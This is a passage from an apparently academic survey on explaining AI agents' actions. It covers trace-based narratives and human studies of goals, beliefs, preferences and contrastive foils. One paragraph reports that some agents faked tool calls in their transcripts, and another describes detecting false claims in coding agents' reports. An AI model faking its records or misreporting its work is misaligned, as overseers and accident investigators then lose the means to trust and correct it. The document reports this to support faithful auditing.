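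Evaluators rated 55% of the narratives based on those reports written in one go as good overall, compared with 97% for the full method. The same narrator wrote both sets, so the difference came from the reports. Most of the advantage in content seems to come from building and checking the report step by step, and a template alone isn't enough.

The full method scored lowest on the third agent, at 0.64. That agent's traces contained mostly internal reasoning and no explicit tool calls, which may have left less to check.

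Vineis and colleagues used a language model as a judge to evaluate more narratives. It also rated the full method higher, but it rated weak explanations too highly. For direct narratives rated by both the judge and human evaluators, the judge's overall approval rate was 83%, compared with 22% for the humans. The judge detected unfaithfulness much better when given the structured report for comparison, identifying 14 of the 16 narratives that people had judged unfaithful.

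All the explanations came from one lightweight model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and a stronger model might need less help. Yang and colleagues provide some evidence on this from the related task of finding false claims in coding agents' reports. They used GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model, and let it search the trace. Simply asking it to find these claims worked fairly well. A detector used the same model to compare each claim with the records, guided by the known types of false claim. It scored 93% on a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, about 13 points higher than simply asking. The added structure still helped, but the gap was much smaller than the one Vineis and colleagues found between their reports.

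Vineis and colleagues tested only question-answering tasks, where what the user wants is fairly clear. A request like "plan a relaxing weekend" would be harder to split into separate requirements. They asked evaluators to rate the narratives but didn't test whether reading them helped ordinary users predict the agent's behaviour.

### What the trace can't show

The method can explain only what the trace records. If the logging software saved the hotel search but not the page of terms that the agent opened next, readers of the report could wrongly conclude that the agent hadn't checked the terms. An agent might also interfere with the record. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into agents that had hacked another company's systems. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The log should therefore be outside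 the agent's control, especially if accident investigators will rely on it.

Even a complete and genuine trace doesn't reveal the inner cause of an action. "Ungrounded" means that the agent acted as if a requirement was met, but the trace contains no evidence that it was. The agent might have lost track of the user's requirement for free cancellation or assumed that the room met it. It might even have learned the Aurora's terms during training, which would have given it a basis for booking that the trace doesn't show. The room may also in fact have free cancellation.

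An engineer could investigate by running the agent again with small changes. If it avoided a hotel listed as "no refunds" but still booked one that listed no terms, it probably hadn't forgotten the condition. Without such a test, the engineer can justifiably say that the agent booked the room without checking the terms, but would be guessing to say that it assumed cancellation was free.

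## Which contents help, and how specific they should be

An explainer that can establish several reasons for an action has to choose which ones to give. Researchers have studied this choice mainly through surveys that describe something an agent did, offer people several explanations and ask which they prefer. The explanations usually differ in more than one way, so it is easy to mistake an effect of wording or length for an effect of mentioning goals or preferences.

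### Kind, specificity and length

The content of an explanation can be a goal, a belief, a preference or a link to a later action. Explanations with the same kind of content can differ in specificity, which is how concretely they name the facts. Suppose Jo, the visiting academic in the coffee example, uses Ann's pod machine. The explanations "I preferred this coffee" and "It's better than the kitchen coffee and cheaper than the shop's" both give a preference, but only the second names the alternatives and what was wrong with them.

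The second answer is also longer, though a specific explanation doesn't have to be. Researchers tend to measure an explanation's length by counting its factors, but a listener has to get through its words, and one preference can take more words to state than two beliefs.

### Five explanations for a cup of coffee

Winikoff and colleagues first tested their explanations on 109 people, whom they recruited through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Everyone read about Jo's three ways of getting coffee. The researchers then divided them at random into three groups and told each group about a different choice. Each person ranked five explanations of the choice. The group that read about Jo using Ann's machine saw these:

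| Explanation | Content |
|---|---|
| "This is the best possible coffee available; I had no money." | Abstract preference and a belief |
| "This is the best possible coffee available." | Abstract preference |
| "This coffee is better than the kitchen and cheaper than in the shop." | Specific preference |
| "I've no money; Ann was in her room." | Beliefs |
| "I wanted coffee; Ann was in her room." | Goal and belief |

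The first and third explanations generally did best. The abstract preference alone came last in two of the three groups, well below the specific preference. Both are preferences, so the kind of content can't explain the difference.

The abstract explanation did well in the group that read about Jo going to the shop. The shop sells the best coffee of the three, so "the best possible coffee" was true and was the reason for the choice. Ann's coffee is the best available only if something rules out the shop, and the abstract explanation leaves out what that was. People in the other groups may therefore have marked it down because it looked false, not because it was vague.

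The first explanation in the table supports this reading. It contains the same abstract sentence but adds that Jo had no money, which rules out the shop, and people clearly preferred it to the abstract sentence alone. So an abstract preference may be good enough if the listener can tell what the agent was comparing and why the better options were unavailable.

Some of the survey's other results are weaker. In two groups, the combination of a preference and a belief had a better average rank than the specific preference alone, but neither difference was statistically significant. Winikoff and colleagues still conclude that preferences are not sufficient by themselves. In the group that read about Ann's machine, the two leading explanations significantly outranked only the abstract one, so that group provides little evidence against explaining the choice by beliefs.

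Between 54% and 69% of each group said they needed no explanation beyond these sentences. Most of the others wanted the system's source code or a dialogue with the system.

### The unexpected bus ticket

*Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour* (Winikoff and Sidorenko, 2023) used a different scenario. SAM, an imaginary phone assistant, has information about how its user gets home: on foot, by bicycle if one is available, or by bus if there is money for the fare. The user normally walks or cycles. One day, as the user is about to leave, the phone announces that SAM has bought a bus ticket, and the surprised user presses a "please explain" button.

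SAM's full explanation has five factors: (1) no bicycle was available, (2) money was available, (3) the bus is faster than walking, and SAM believes speed matters most to the user, (4) SAM had to buy a ticket so that the user could take the bus, and (5) SAM wanted to let the user catch the bus. The 74 people who completed the survey ranked this explanation and four shorter ones, which they saw in random order.

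| Contents of the explanation | Place in the ranking |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and preference | First |
| Beliefs, preference, link and goal | Joint second |
| Preference | Joint second |
| Beliefs | Joint last |
| Beliefs and goal | Joint last |

The joint places are those where the researchers found no statistically significant difference.

Before ranking the explanations, people rated each one on three seven-point scales: believability (whether they could imagine a human giving it), acceptability (whether it was a valid explanation of what the software did), and comprehensibility (whether they understood it). Comprehensibility was therefore self-reported rather than tested.

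People found the full explanation among the most acceptable and about as comprehensible as the best of the others. But they found it less believable than the preference alone or the preference with the beliefs. This is understandable, since few people would give five reasons for buying a bus ticket. The preference alone was believable but less acceptable than the preference with the beliefs. No explanation scored significantly higher than the preference with the beliefs on any scale.

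### What the change in odds means

Winikoff and Sidorenko also used the rankings to estimate how each kind of content changed the odds that people would prefer an explanation. Odds compare how often something happens with how often it doesn't. If 9 people choose an explanation and 3 don't, the odds in its favour are 9 to 3, or 3 to 1.

Adding a preference increased the odds that people would choose an explanation by 1,002%. If two explanations were equally popular, adding a preference to one would raise its odds from 1:1 to about 11:1. Its share would therefore rise from 50% to about 92%, not tenfold. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for the other contents.

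| Content added | Change in odds | New odds, starting from 1 to 1 | Share choosing the version with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | +1,002% | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| Beliefs | +127% | 2.3 to 1 | 69% |
| Goal | +72% | 1.7 to 1 | 63% |
| Link | −69% | 0.3 to 1 | 24% |

The difference between beliefs and goals was not significant, so the survey doesn't show that one is better than the other.

The size of the preference effect is also uncertain. Two of the five explanations differed only in whether they included the preference. When the researchers modelled the rankings of whole explanations, they estimated odds of about 4.7 to 1 in favour of the version with the preference, rather than 11 to 1. At those odds, people would still choose that version over the other more than 80% of the time.

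The scenario may have favoured preferences. The user expected to walk or cycle, so a good answer has to address both. The missing bicycle explains why the user couldn't cycle, but only the preference for the faster journey rules out walking. If a flood had closed the footpath, a belief would have ruled out walking, and SAM would have had no preference to report. The result may therefore mean that people want to know why the agent passed over an alternative, and that a preference explains this when the alternative was available.

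### Links and length

The result on links is hard to interpret because only one explanation contained a link, and it was also the longest. People may have disliked the link, or they may have found five factors too many. The statistical model could not separate these effects, so its estimate for links includes any penalty for length. Winikoff and Sidorenko acknowledge this and don't recommend removing links. A better test would compare an explanation that gives only the beliefs and preference with one that adds a link and one that adds some other sentence of the same length.

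People also learned very little from this link, since nearly everyone knows that bus passengers need a ticket. But when a robot opens a dishwasher before fetching the cups, the user may have missed the link between the two actions.

The survey results don't support making explanations as short as possible. People ranked the full explanation above the beliefs alone, which contained two factors in only eight words. The preference alone was a single factor but took 27 words, so it was shorter than the beliefs in number of factors but much longer in word count. Winikoff and Sidorenko conclude that explanations with a single factor are too short. The main evidence is that people ranked the preference with the beliefs above the preference alone.

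The survey also asked how far people trusted SAM because it could give a relevant explanation. People with more trust in technology generally gave SAM higher scores, but the correlation was moderate (0.46), so the explanations could also have affected trust. The study doesn't show whether they did, because it had no comparison group without explanations.

### Goals and beliefs in earlier experiments

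Maaike Harbers and Joost Broekens had already run experiments on whether goals or beliefs make better explanations. They wanted virtual characters in training simulations to explain themselves, so that a trainee firefighter, for example, could learn from a simulated colleague's decisions. *Guidelines for Developing Explainable Cognitive Models*, which they wrote with colleagues, compares three of these experiments.

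In the first, eight Dutch navy instructors played through a fire on board a ship and then explained the characters' actions as they would to trainees. Of their 88 explanations, 62 had one factor and 26 had two. Every factor could be classed as either a belief (52) or a goal (62). When the instructors chose from ready-made explanations instead, they mostly chose goals.

The second experiment was about a house fire, and its 20 participants knew nothing about firefighting. For each of 16 actions by the leading firefighter, they chose the most useful of four explanations: the goal directly above the action in the goal tree, the goal one level higher, the belief that enabled the action, or the next step. The third experiment was about making pancakes, which all 30 participants knew how to do. On a scale from 1 to 5, ten participants rated explanations that gave the goal directly above the action,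 ten rated enabling beliefs, and ten rated next steps.

| Type of action | House fire: chose the goal directly above | House fire: chose the belief | Pancakes: rating of the goal | Pancakes: rating of the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of several things to do in any order | 25% | 50% | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| A step in a fixed sequence | 43% | 34% | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| One option chosen from several | 8% | 85% | 3.0 | 2.4 |
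| Something to do only in certain conditions | 2% | 97% | Not tested | Not tested |

People watching the house fire strongly preferred explanations that gave the firefighter's beliefs when the firefighter had chosen between options or had acted only because a condition held. This makes sense, because they learn from the belief what was different about this case. For steps in a sequence, goals did slightly better. In the pancake results, however, goals were ahead of beliefs for all three types of action.

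In *User Evaluated Explainable BDI Agents*, Broekens, Harbers and colleagues found that the best kind of explanation depended on the type of action, though not in the way they had predicted. For actions that a cook could do in any order, explanations that gave the next step got the highest rating in the experiment, 3.4. For the other two types of action, they got only 1.8 and 2.0. An explanation by the next step works much like a link, so these ratings are another reason not to treat links as useless in general.

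An explanation can also contain the right kind of content and still be uninformative, even if it is specific. Harbers and colleagues give the example "I cycle to the shop because I want to go to the shop," in which the goal directly above the action only repeats part of it. In such cases they recommend giving the goal one level up, which here is to buy ingredients. That goal is more general and doesn't mention the shop, but it is more useful to someone who can already see where the cyclist is heading.

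### Giving both a goal and a belief

Pancake makers also saw the goal tree and marked which factors in it they would use to explain each action. They chose 1.7 on average, often a goal and a belief together. Broekens and colleagues concluded that every action seemed to need at least one factor in addition to the goal directly above it.

Kopecka, Such and Luck, in *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition*, tested explanations that combine a goal and a belief on 468 people in the UK. Each person read descriptions of 28 actions by a household robot, each with one explanation, and rated how useful the explanation was for understanding the action. The explanation either gave the robot's goal, its belief or both, or just repeated the action. When the robot had prepared a meal, for instance, the belief was that it was nearly mealtime.

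Each person rated seven explanations of each type from 1 to 7, so the highest possible total was 49. The median total was 42 for the goal and belief together, 38 for the belief alone, 36 for the goal alone and 20 for repeating the action. The combination scored significantly higher than either part, but it also contained more information and more words. Comparing it with two goals or two beliefs would have shown whether people valued the mixture or just having a second factor.

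The difference between goals and beliefs was again small. It was not significant at first, but beliefs scored significantly higher after Kopecka and colleagues subtracted each person's score for the repeated actions. Subtracting the same number from both scores can't change which is higher, so the second result probably comes from a more sensitive test, which left out the repeated actions, rather than from a new pattern in the ratings.

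### Children and adults

People may want different explanations for the same action. In *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots*, Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues (2017) studied 19 children with type 1 diabetes and 19 parents from the same diabetes camp. A small humanoid robot described nine things it had done for a fictional child, Jimmy, and offered two explanations for each, one based on a belief and the other on a goal. For example, it had told Jimmy to take sugar when his blood sugar was low. The belief was that Jimmy didn't yet know how to correct this, and the goal was to teach him to cope with it.

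Both groups usually chose the goal, the median adult for seven of the nine actions and the median child for six. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but a difference of one action in nine should matter little to a designer. The researchers suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested. Adults may like to know the purpose of instruction, or the children may have been more eager to see things from the robot's point of view.

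The explanation people prefer won't necessarily have the effect a designer wants. Kaptein's *Explaining Robot Behaviour* concludes that children may follow a robot's suggestions more often if it gives no explanation. The experiment lasted about three months and involved 48 children using a diabetes app. One possible reason is that the explanation revealed what a task was meant to teach, and children skipped the task because they thought they already knew the material. If so, the explanation may have helped them decide for themselves.

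### More specific explanations in a self-driving car

The coffee survey varied both how true an explanation seemed and how specific it was. Daniel Omeiza and colleagues studied specificity more directly in *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023). They put 39 people in a driving simulator, where a simulated self-driving car explained aloud what it was doing. Abstract explanations might mention a road user ahead, for instance, while specific ones would mention a cyclist.

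Both versions made passengers feel safer and less anxious, to a similar degree. Only the specific explanations affected how much passengers wanted to take over the driving. This matters for design because passengers could cause an accident by taking over unnecessarily, or miss a chance to prevent one by not taking over when the car can't interpret the situation.

In *A Transparency Paradox?* (2024), Omeiza and colleagues studied how explanations affect passengers when a self-driving car misperceives its surroundings. Specific explanations made passengers feel safer if the car made very few such errors, but made them more anxious when the explanations revealed errors. For example, if the car reports a cyclist and the passenger sees a pedestrian, the passenger learns that the car has made a mistake. The term "road user" would hide the mistake because it covers both.

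That anxiety may be justified, even if it is unwelcome to the passenger and probably to the manufacturer. A vaguer explanation would hide the evidence of the error without making the car safer. Vagueness didn't reliably reassure people either, since abstract explanations that hid the car's errors were associated with lower feelings of safety. Engineers and investigators need specific explanations even more, because they have to find the error. A passenger who can do nothing about the error might benefit more from a car that slows down or hands over control safely.

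### When naming a goal helps

Naming the goal worked well with the diabetes families and the pancake makers, added only a little to SAM's explanation, and worked badly for most of the actions at the house fire. A likely reason for these mixed results is that naming a goal helps mainly when the listener doesn't already know it. This is an inference from studies with different tasks and measures, none of which tested it by varying what people knew about the goal.

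SAM's goal was to let the user catch the bus, which anyone could guess from the ticket. A firefighter's goal at a house fire, to put out the fire or rescue people, is similarly obvious, but an outsider may not know what the firefighter has noticed. The robot's goal of teaching Jimmy is less obvious, because telling a child to take sugar could simply be a way to treat him. Gyevnar and colleagues' driving study also fits this pattern, since raters valued references to the car's purpose and hadn't been told where it was going.

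The navy instructors and pancake makers knew their tasks and leaned towards goals, while the people who knew nothing about firefighting leaned towards beliefs. This difference between experts and novices seems to count against the idea that people want only what they don't know, since one might then expect experts to have the least use for goals.

Harbers and colleagues offer two explanations that would reduce the conflict. Beliefs are generally harder to infer than goals, so novices may have gained more from hearing them. Experts may also pay more attention to the purpose of an action, or fail to realise that a trainee could guess that purpose. The instructors were choosing explanations for trainees, so their choices don't directly show what they would have wanted to hear themselves.

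Someone can also know a task well without knowing what an agent is trying to do at a particular moment. An experienced cook who sees someone heat a pan understands the conditions for doing so but may not know whether pancakes or an omelette will follow, so stating the goal would tell the cook something new. A person who has just asked for pancakes already knows the goal and would learn more from hearing that the batter is ready.

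Researchers could test the inference by telling half the listeners the agent's goal in advance, then asking everyone to compare explanations with and without the goal. If the inference is right, including the goal should help the uninformed half much more. The explanations would need to be equally long, and the goals would need to add information that the action doesn't give.

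## Filtering out factors that do not answer the question

Some of the factors an explainer collects from a goal tree repeat one another, so it can cut the repeats without knowing anything about the listener. It can often cut much more if it knows what the listener expected to happen instead. Winikoff's *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* gives rules for both kinds of cut and tests the resulting answers on people.

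### Rules that shorten any answer

Three rules apply whatever the listener expected. The explainer drops:

- a general goal, if the tree also contains the particular way the agent chose to achieve it
- a condition that the agent brought about itself in an earlier, necessary step
- the fact that an alternative was unavailable, if the options could never be available together, as with plans for an open door and a shut one

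The rule about goals cut Jo's answer about the staff card from eight factors to six. It applies only to OR nodes, where the chosen option implies the goal above it. A step in a sequence is only part of the goal above it, so it doesn't imply that goal. Someone who hears that Jo wanted a staff card can't tell that the aim was coffee, so the explainer keeps "I wanted to get kitchen coffee".

The other two rules do not change that answer. Getting the card was Jo's first step, so no earlier step could have brought about its conditions, and all three ways of getting coffee can be available at once.

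The rule about earlier steps matters more for questions about the end of a plan. Suppose someone asks why Jo got coffee from the kitchen machine. Jo had to be in the kitchen with a card in hand, but Jo's earlier steps of fetching the card and walking there had met both conditions. The explanation leaves out those two conditions and the general goal of getting coffee, which reduces the eight factors to five. It keeps "I had my own card" because nothing Jo did that morning made it true.

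The rule about goals relies on option names that indicate the goal, as "Get kitchen coffee" does by including the word "coffee". If a robot's options for recharging were called "go to bay 3" and "go to bay 7", the rule would drop "I wanted to recharge" and leave the listener with "I wanted to go to bay 3".

### What a contrastive question adds

A contrastive question names the foil, as in "why did you do X rather than F?" Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes it from a similar question that compares two situations. "Why did you get your own card rather than a colleague's?" is about two actions that exclude each other on a single occasion. "Why did you get your own card today when you borrowed one yesterday?" compares events that both happened, on different days. Jo could answer the first question by saying that Jo always prefers to use the card with Jo's name on it, but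 the answer to the second may be that Jo left it at home yesterday.

Winikoff's filter answers the "rather than" question. It works on the trace of a single run, so it has no information about yesterday.

To apply the filter, start at the action and at the foil and follow the branches of the tree upwards. The two paths meet at some goal, and from there to the top they are the same. A reason from above the meeting point would explain the foil just as well as the action, so it can't explain why the agent did one and not the other. The agent chose between them at the meeting point, so the reasons for that choice must stay. In more detail, the filter:

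- drops every goal that lies above both the action and the foil, and every condition attached to such a goal
- keeps the pre-conditions of the action itself, but drops those of earlier actions
- keeps preferences and failed conditions from choices at or below the meeting point, and drops those from choices above it

If the agent goes through its options in a fixed order, the filter also drops any failed option that comes before the foil's branch, because the agent would have had to pass over that option to reach the foil too.

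Winikoff justifies dropping the earlier pre-conditions by citing the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people in conversation expect each other to be relevant and to say neither too much nor too little. Someone who asks about the staff card presumably found nothing odd before that point, or they would have asked about it. This assumption is reasonable for a listener who has watched from the start, but one who has just walked in may be asking about the first thing they saw.

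The table shows what happens to Jo's six factors with two different foils.

| Factor | "…rather than a colleague's card?" | "…rather than going to the shop?" |
|---|---|---|
| I wanted to get kitchen coffee | Dropped | Kept |
| I had my own card | Kept | Kept |
| A staff card was available | Dropped | Kept |
| Ann was not in her office | Dropped | Kept |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | Kept | Kept |
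| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Dropped | Kept |

In Winikoff's example, the foil is a colleague's card, and the paths meet at "get a staff card". The factors about where to get coffee lie above that point, so the answer includes only that Jo had a card and preferred to use it.

The last column follows from the same definitions, but the filter removes nothing. The paths to the card and to the shop meet only at the top of the tree. Ann's absence and the choice between two cards don't help explain why Jo didn't go to the shop, but the filter keeps both because it mostly selects factors by their position in the tree. A person would probably just say, "I preferred kitchen coffee."

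*Ex-Plan* makes a narrower comparison between the plan the agent followed and a plan that contains the foil. It lists the conditions that only the foil's plan requires. For the robot that ordered beer when its owner expected it to fetch one, both methods reduce the explanation to the fact that the fridge had no beer.

Even an explanation based on a narrow comparison can include more than the listener needs. *Ex-Plan* also explains why a cleaning robot cleaned the kitchen when someone expected it to clean the dining room. The explanation gives two conditions that failed: the dining room was no longer next on the robot's list, and the room was crowded. The robot had changed its list because of the crowd, so mentioning only the crowd would probably have satisfied the listener.

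### When nobody states the foil

People often leave out the foil, as they did in most of the why-questions that Wachowiak and colleagues collected. Winikoff therefore considers every valid foil, which is roughly any action the agent could have taken instead. The explainer works out the contrastive answer for each one and combines the answers, so it drops a factor only if it would be irrelevant whichever foil the listener had in mind.

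This is cautious, but it can undo the filtering. If someone asks Jo, "Why did you get your own staff card?" without naming an alternative, the valid foils are getting a colleague's card, walking to Ann's office and walking to the shop. The comparison with walking to the shop is enough to bring back all six factors.

Winikoff uses a shortcut to identify valid foils without searching every possible run. The action and the foil must be on different branches of the same OR node, and each must be a possible first action on its branch. Jo's walk to the kitchen has no valid foil by this test because it comes second in a fixed sequence. With no foils, there are no answers to combine, so the explainer would have to give the ordinary answer instead.

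### How much shorter the answers get

Winikoff measured how much the filter shortens answers, using 1,000 randomly generated goal trees. Each tree had at least 20 nodes and at most five levels, and each goal had two to five children. For every action and every valid foil, a program counted the factors in the full answer and in the contrastive one. The contrastive answer could never be longer, because the filter only removes factors.

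Contrastive answers left out the most factors when the full answers were longest. When full answers had more than about 10 factors, the median length of the contrastive answers stayed roughly the same, however long the full answers were. Contrastive answers were also much shorter than full answers for two trees from a programming competition, one for a lift controller and one for a logistics system.

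These results apply to questions with a named foil. The program recorded the length for each foil separately and didn't measure the combined answer that an explainer would give when the foil is unstated. The conditions in a random tree have names like "P17", so the test couldn't show whether the remaining factors were the ones a listener would want.

### The pancake robot and the rescue drone

Winikoff therefore ran an experiment with people recruited through Prolific, an online research panel. The analysis covered 104 of the 161 responses. It excluded 30 that failed at least one of two attention checks and another 27 with inconsistent answers about trust.

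Each person read about three actions by a robot making pancakes and three by a search-and-rescue drone. They got a full explanation of each action, a contrastive one, or none, depending on their randomly assigned group. They said how much they trusted the system and whether it had done what it should. Those who got explanations also rated them. At the end, everyone said whether they preferred the full or the contrastive explanation of each action.

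| Action | Factors in full answer | Contrastive answer | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | 5 | All the ingredients are at home | Contrastive |
| 2. Robot mixes by hand | 3 | It has no mixer | Contrastive |
| 3. Robot flips the pancake with a spatula | 4 | It has a spatula | Full |
| 4. Drone flies towards a charging station | 4 | It was not at the charging station | Full |
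| 5. Drone hands supplies to a first responder | 7 | It is there, it has the supplies, and they are undelivered | No significant preference |
| 6. Drone flies towards the depot | 7 | It has no supplies and is not at the depot | Opinions split |

Winikoff had expected people to prefer the contrastive answers for all six actions, but they did so for only two, and in both cases the answer had a single factor. Winikoff and Sidorenko had found single-factor explanations too short, but "I do not have a mixer" seems to be enough for someone wondering why a robot is stirring by hand.

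People who got contrastive answers trusted both systems more than people who got full answers, and the difference was statistically significant for each system. With contrastive answers, the median trust score was 3.5 out of 5 for the pancake robot and 3.67 for the drone. With full answers, the medians were 3.0 for one system and 3.17 for the other, but the paper is inconsistent about which score belongs to which system. People who got contrastive answers were also more confident that the robot had acted correctly in the first two scenarios, and they felt they understood it better in the second.

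Median trust without an explanation was 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone. Both scores fall between those for full and contrastive answers, and neither differs significantly from them. So the experiment supports contrastive answers over full ones, but it doesn't show that either kind builds more trust than giving no explanation.

For the spatula and the charging station, people who got the full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who got no explanation (p = 0.010 and p = 0.012). Contrastive answers did not significantly change people's confidence compared with no explanation.

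These were also the two actions for which people preferred the full answer. The two findings are compatible because the final part of the survey asked people to choose between two explanations, without the option of having none. They could prefer the longer one even if both left them less confident than no explanation would have.

Winikoff suggests that overly long or complex explanations may reduce trust and confidence. Length alone is unlikely to be the cause here, because the answers about the spatula and the charging station had only four factors each, while the seven-factor answers about the drone's deliveries had no detectable effect on confidence. The full and contrastive groups also gave similar ratings when asked whether the level of detail was right.

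The content may have raised doubts instead, though nobody has tested this. In the charging scenario, the drone has just accepted a request to guide a first responder. Its full explanation for flying off to charge includes "I have not received any new requests", which could make a reader wonder whether it has forgotten the responder.

The drop in confidence also needs confirming. With about 35 people in each group, one scenario can easily produce an odd result, and Winikoff looked for this effect in six scenarios. The reported p-values seem to be corrected for comparing three groups but not for testing six scenarios. With that further correction, neither result would be significant. The differences in trust between full and contrastive answers would remain significant after correcting for testing two systems.

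The agents in these scenarios were meant to be behaving sensibly, so Winikoff could treat higher trust as a success. A scenario where the robot made a mistake would have shown whether contrastive answers also raise trust in an agent that doesn't deserve it.

### The spatula answer

The third scenario shows how the filter can remove the wrong factors. A robot with a spatula is cooking a pancake, and it flips the pancake when the first side is ready. The full explanation is that the first side was ready, the robot wanted to cook pancakes, it wanted to make pancakes, and it had a spatula. The contrastive explanation is only "I did this because I have a spatula."

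The foil for that answer was flipping the pancake by tossing it in the air. The first side must be ready whether the robot tosses the pancake or uses a spatula, so the filter removed that fact as common to both. Having a spatula distinguishes the two methods, so the answer is a good one for someone who had expected a toss.

Few people expect a robot to toss a pancake, so someone who asks why it flipped one is more likely to wonder why it didn't wait than why it didn't toss it. The answer is that the first side was ready. Winikoff thinks this mismatch plausibly explains why people preferred the full answer, which included that fact along with two goals that hardly anyone needed to hear.

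The explanation about the charging station may have failed in the same way. The contrastive answer was that the drone flew towards the station "instead of charging the battery" because it hadn't reached the station yet. A reader who had just learned that the drone had agreed to guide a responder would probably have expected it to guide the responder. The answer named its foil, but that doesn't help much if the reader never considered that alternative. The useful fact was that the battery was low, which the filter removed because a low battery is equally a reason to charge and to fly to the charger.

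Combining the answers for all valid foils might not have fixed the pancake explanation, because a valid foil has to be an action in the tree and waiting usually isn't one. The explanation also depends on where the programmer puts each pre-condition. The filter keeps the pre-conditions of the action itself, so the programmer must have attached "the first side is ready" to a goal shared by both ways of flipping. If it had been a pre-condition of using the spatula, the filter would have kept it.

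### Guessing the foil

An explainer that filters by a foil therefore needs the listener's foil. One simple guess is that the listener expected the agent not to take the action. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, build on this idea with a program that schedules hospital nurses. The program gives penalty points to schedules that break its policies. For example, a shift with one nurse when it needs three adds seven points, and splitting up a nurse's days off adds three. To explain an assignment, the explainer reports the bad result that would have occurred without it.

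This suits questions about whether to do something, but not questions about which way to do it. If the foil is not getting a card at all, Jo's answer is that the coffee machine requires one. A colleague who had offered to lend Jo a card would learn nothing from that answer. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) illustrates the opposite mistake with the bank robber Willie Sutton. When asked why he robbed banks, Sutton replied that that was where the money was. He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed them at all.

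An explainer can also guess that the listener expected something very similar to what happened. *Ex-Plan* uses a limited form of this guess. The user must name the action they expected. If several plans contain that action, the explainer picks the plan whose conditions overlap most with those of the plan the agent followed.

Besch and Gerstenberg tested what people rely on when they work out a foil. They gave 200 people in the United States 15 short scenarios, each with three options. In one scenario, Frank is in a hot room and would like it cooler, but Sally opens the window. One group read the question "Why did Sally open the window?" and chose the alternative they thought the asker had in mind. The other three groups didn't see that question. One of them chose what could happen next, before learning what Sally did. Another chose the alternative closest to what she did, and the third chose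 what could have happened instead.

The foils that the first group chose correlated most strongly with what people thought could have happened instead (0.82), followed by the closest alternative (0.62) and what could happen next (0.58). This makes sense in the example. Before Sally acts, a reader may expect Frank to do something about the heat. Once she has opened the window, it seems more natural to ask why she didn't turn on the air conditioning. An explainer should therefore start from what the agent did and consider what else an observer would have found reasonable at that point, which would probably rule out tossing the pancake.

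However, the first group was guessing what an imaginary questioner meant, and they were told to assume that this person knew as much about the scene as they did. Their agreement shows which foil seems natural to most people, but a real user with different information may have another one in mind.

Besch and Gerstenberg gave the same task to four language models. Llama-3.1-70B chose the most popular human foil in 12 of the 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2 in 10. Two much smaller models chose it in 6 and 5, about as many as random guessing would get. Newer models may do better, but the researchers advise that chatbot users may need to state the foil.

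For decisions that many people make, an explainer could predict the foil from data. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters. One character, Natalie, is 62 and wants stronger muscles and more flexibility. A model trained on other people's choices predicted that many would pick resistance training for her. The AI recommended pilates and explained only how the two differed for Natalie, mainly that pilates does more for flexibility.

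The researchers then tested 628 people on new characters without any help. The scores are adjusted for how well people did beforehand.

| Help during practice | Correct answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| Contrast with a predicted foil | 47% |
| Contrast with the person's own earlier choice | 43% |
| Contrast with a random foil | 41% |
| Reasons for the AI's choice only | 39% |
| No AI | 32% |

Predicted foils led to significantly more learning than one-sided reasons. Their advantage over random foils was only marginally significant, so the evidence that predicting the foil works better than picking one at random is only suggestive. Learning did not differ significantly between predicted foils and the person's own choice, which is the only foil that needs no guessing. These explanations advised people on their own decisions, whereas Jo and the drone were explaining decisions they had made themselves.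 Data on what people expect an agent to do in an unusual situation would also be much harder to collect.

People who were asked for their own choice first felt less competent and less free than those who saw a predicted foil. This is probably less of a problem when someone has already asked why, because asking "Instead of what?" doesn't interrupt them or judge their decision. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* also recommends letting users name the foil themselves.

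Users can't always name the foil because, as *Ex-Plan* points out, they may not know what alternatives the agent had or what it calls them. The explainer could offer two or three likely foils to choose from, including "do nothing yet", which a goal tree tends to omit. If it has to guess, it can at least state the guess in its answer. "I used the spatula instead of tossing the pancake because I had one" still doesn't help someone who wondered about the timing, but it shows them that the robot answered a different question, so they can ask again.

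## Ranking causes by how much they changed the outcome

Every action has far more causes than anyone could list. Comparing an action with its foil removes the causes they share, but several others may remain. *Causal Judgment in the Wild* describes an imaginary machine that gives complete explanations. When scientists ask it why a forest caught fire, it starts with the lightning, the dry leaves and the drought and goes on to causes as general as the laws of thermodynamics, while a person would mention only the lightning.

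Suppose a self-driving car is following another car in the right-hand lane. The car ahead slows down to turn right, and the self-driving car moves into the left lane. If its passenger asks why, there are many true answers: the car ahead slowed down, the left lane was free, the passenger had asked to go to the station, the battery was full, and someone had built a road with two lanes. An explainer needs a way to decide which of these matter most.

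### How people choose among causes

Miller cites an analysis of a story about a fatal car accident. The story is a few paragraphs long and contains over 20 events and 30 causes, but people mention very few of the causes when they explain the accident. His survey describes several criteria that seem to guide which ones they choose.

| Criterion | People favour a cause that… | In the lane change |
|---|---|---|
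| Abnormality | Is unusual | The car ahead slowed down, while the left lane was as free as before |
| Intention and control | Someone chose to bring about | The other driver decided to turn right |
| Necessity | The outcome couldn't have happened without | The car ahead slowed down, and the left lane was free |
| Sufficiency | Needs no help from other causes | None quite does, since a slow car ahead also requires a free lane |
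| Robustness | Would have had the same effect in slightly different circumstances | A slow car ahead would prompt a lane change in rain or sunshine |

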